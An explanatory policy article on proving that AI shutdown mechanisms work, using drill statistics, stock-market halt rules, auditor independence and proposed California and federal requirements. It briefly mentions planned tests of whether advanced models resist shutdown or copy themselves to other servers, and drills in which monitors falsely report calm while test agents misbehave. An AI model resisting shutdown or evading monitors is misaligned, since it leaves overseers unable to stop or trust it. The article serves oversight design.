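If a switch fails with probability p each time, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A switch that fails one time in 20 has a 21 percent chance of passing 30 drills in a row, so 30 successes are weak evidence against a failure rate of 5 percent. Even a switch that fails one time in ten has a 4 percent chance of passing all 30.

The usual way to state this is to find the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

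(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The drills rule out higher failure rates with 95 percent confidence. For more than about 20 drills, 3 / n is a good approximation.

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Time needed at one a month | Time needed at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 4 months | 4 days |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years | 1 month |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years | 8 years |

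The first row has four trials, the same number as the market halts of March 2020. Those four successes alone would be consistent with a mechanism that fails half the time, so confidence in it also has to come from the regular tests. One failure in 30 drills would raise the second row's limit from 9.5 to about 15 percent.

Monthly drills take too long to show that a switch is highly reliable. Daily automated drills on a small part of the fleet are frequent enough to show this, but they mainly test whether the command is delivered, not whether the person on duty at 3 a.m. will give the order. Calculating reliability from past drills also assumes that the system stays the same, so a company that rewrites its control software every few months has to treat much of its earlier record as out of date.

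### Drills on calm days

A larger problem is that the formula applies only to conditions like those of the drills. If one emergency in five also disables the login system that the stop command needs, the switch will fail in at least 20 percent of emergencies. Yet all 300 drills under normal conditions may succeed, and another 3,000 wouldn't reveal the problem. This kind of common-cause failure made Facebook's backup channel useless.

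Some drills therefore have to include deliberate failures. The organisers could block the normal login, overload the network, or declare that the first person on the duty list can't be reached. They could also have the monitors report that all is well while test agents misbehave. Each drill checks only for one shared weakness that someone has already thought of, so a company would learn more from ten different drills than from a hundred identical ones.

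The stock market has had such a weakness. Every American halt depends on the S&P 500, which one company calculates in three separate data centres. At the time of the Working Group's study there was no fully independent backup, so a software error common to all three could have left every exchange without its trigger. The four successful halts did not reveal this weakness, which the Working Group found by examining how the system was built. It recommended that another organisation calculate the index separately, and the index company said it intended to arrange this.

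### Who checks the switch

A company that grades its own drills can define success loosely, even under a regulator. Under the stock market rule, major trading firms must attest once a year that they "are able to or have attempted to" process the halt and restart messages, so a firm that tried and failed can still sign. The version approved in 2022 closes most of this gap by requiring the firm to state which messages it couldn't process. The exchanges must also send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt, and they must review any fall of more than 5 percent, which covers near misses.

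Under the proposals in California's November report, AI developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, CalMatters reported. Periodic independent tests would also examine whether advanced models can resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers, according to Al Bayan. Such tests are more ambitious than checking whether a command reaches its target, and more useful, since a drill with a cooperative model doesn't show what an uncooperative one would do.

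The testers would be licensed organisations with enough access to the models to test them, and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. The testing could build on two laws that California Governor Newsom has already signed, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. He has ordered agencies to speed up both.

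Auditors who depend on AI companies for work may be lenient with them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The report proposes that the state be able to revoke licences and consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Assignment seems the stronger measure because auditors would no longer need to please the client. METR's review in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, which suggests outsiders with good access can find faults that matter to a shutdown.

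After a company confirms that it has carried out a stop order, the federal AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to verify this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The bill does not require a drill beforehand or say how much evidence is enough. An auditor who relied on telemetry, the records that the system produces about itself, could repeat the company's own false confirmation. The lack of a required drill is the larger gap, but the Secretary could probably fill it when writing the rules on shutdown capability, by requiring companies to prove each year that the capability works.

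As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published the results of a fleet-wide shutdown drill. Guidelight AI Standards, an outside organisation, has compared how well companies are prepared to contain a rogue model, including their shutdown mechanisms and use of independent audits. It ranked OpenAI highest and Anthropic and Meta lowest, according to Cobo, a company that sells digital wallets for AI agents. But Guidelight used public information, so its ranking reflects what companies have disclosed, not how quickly they can stop a model. The best public figure for how long a developer takes to stop a model that customers are using is still the four and a half hours Anthropic took in June. Anthropic spent part of that time arguing with officials.
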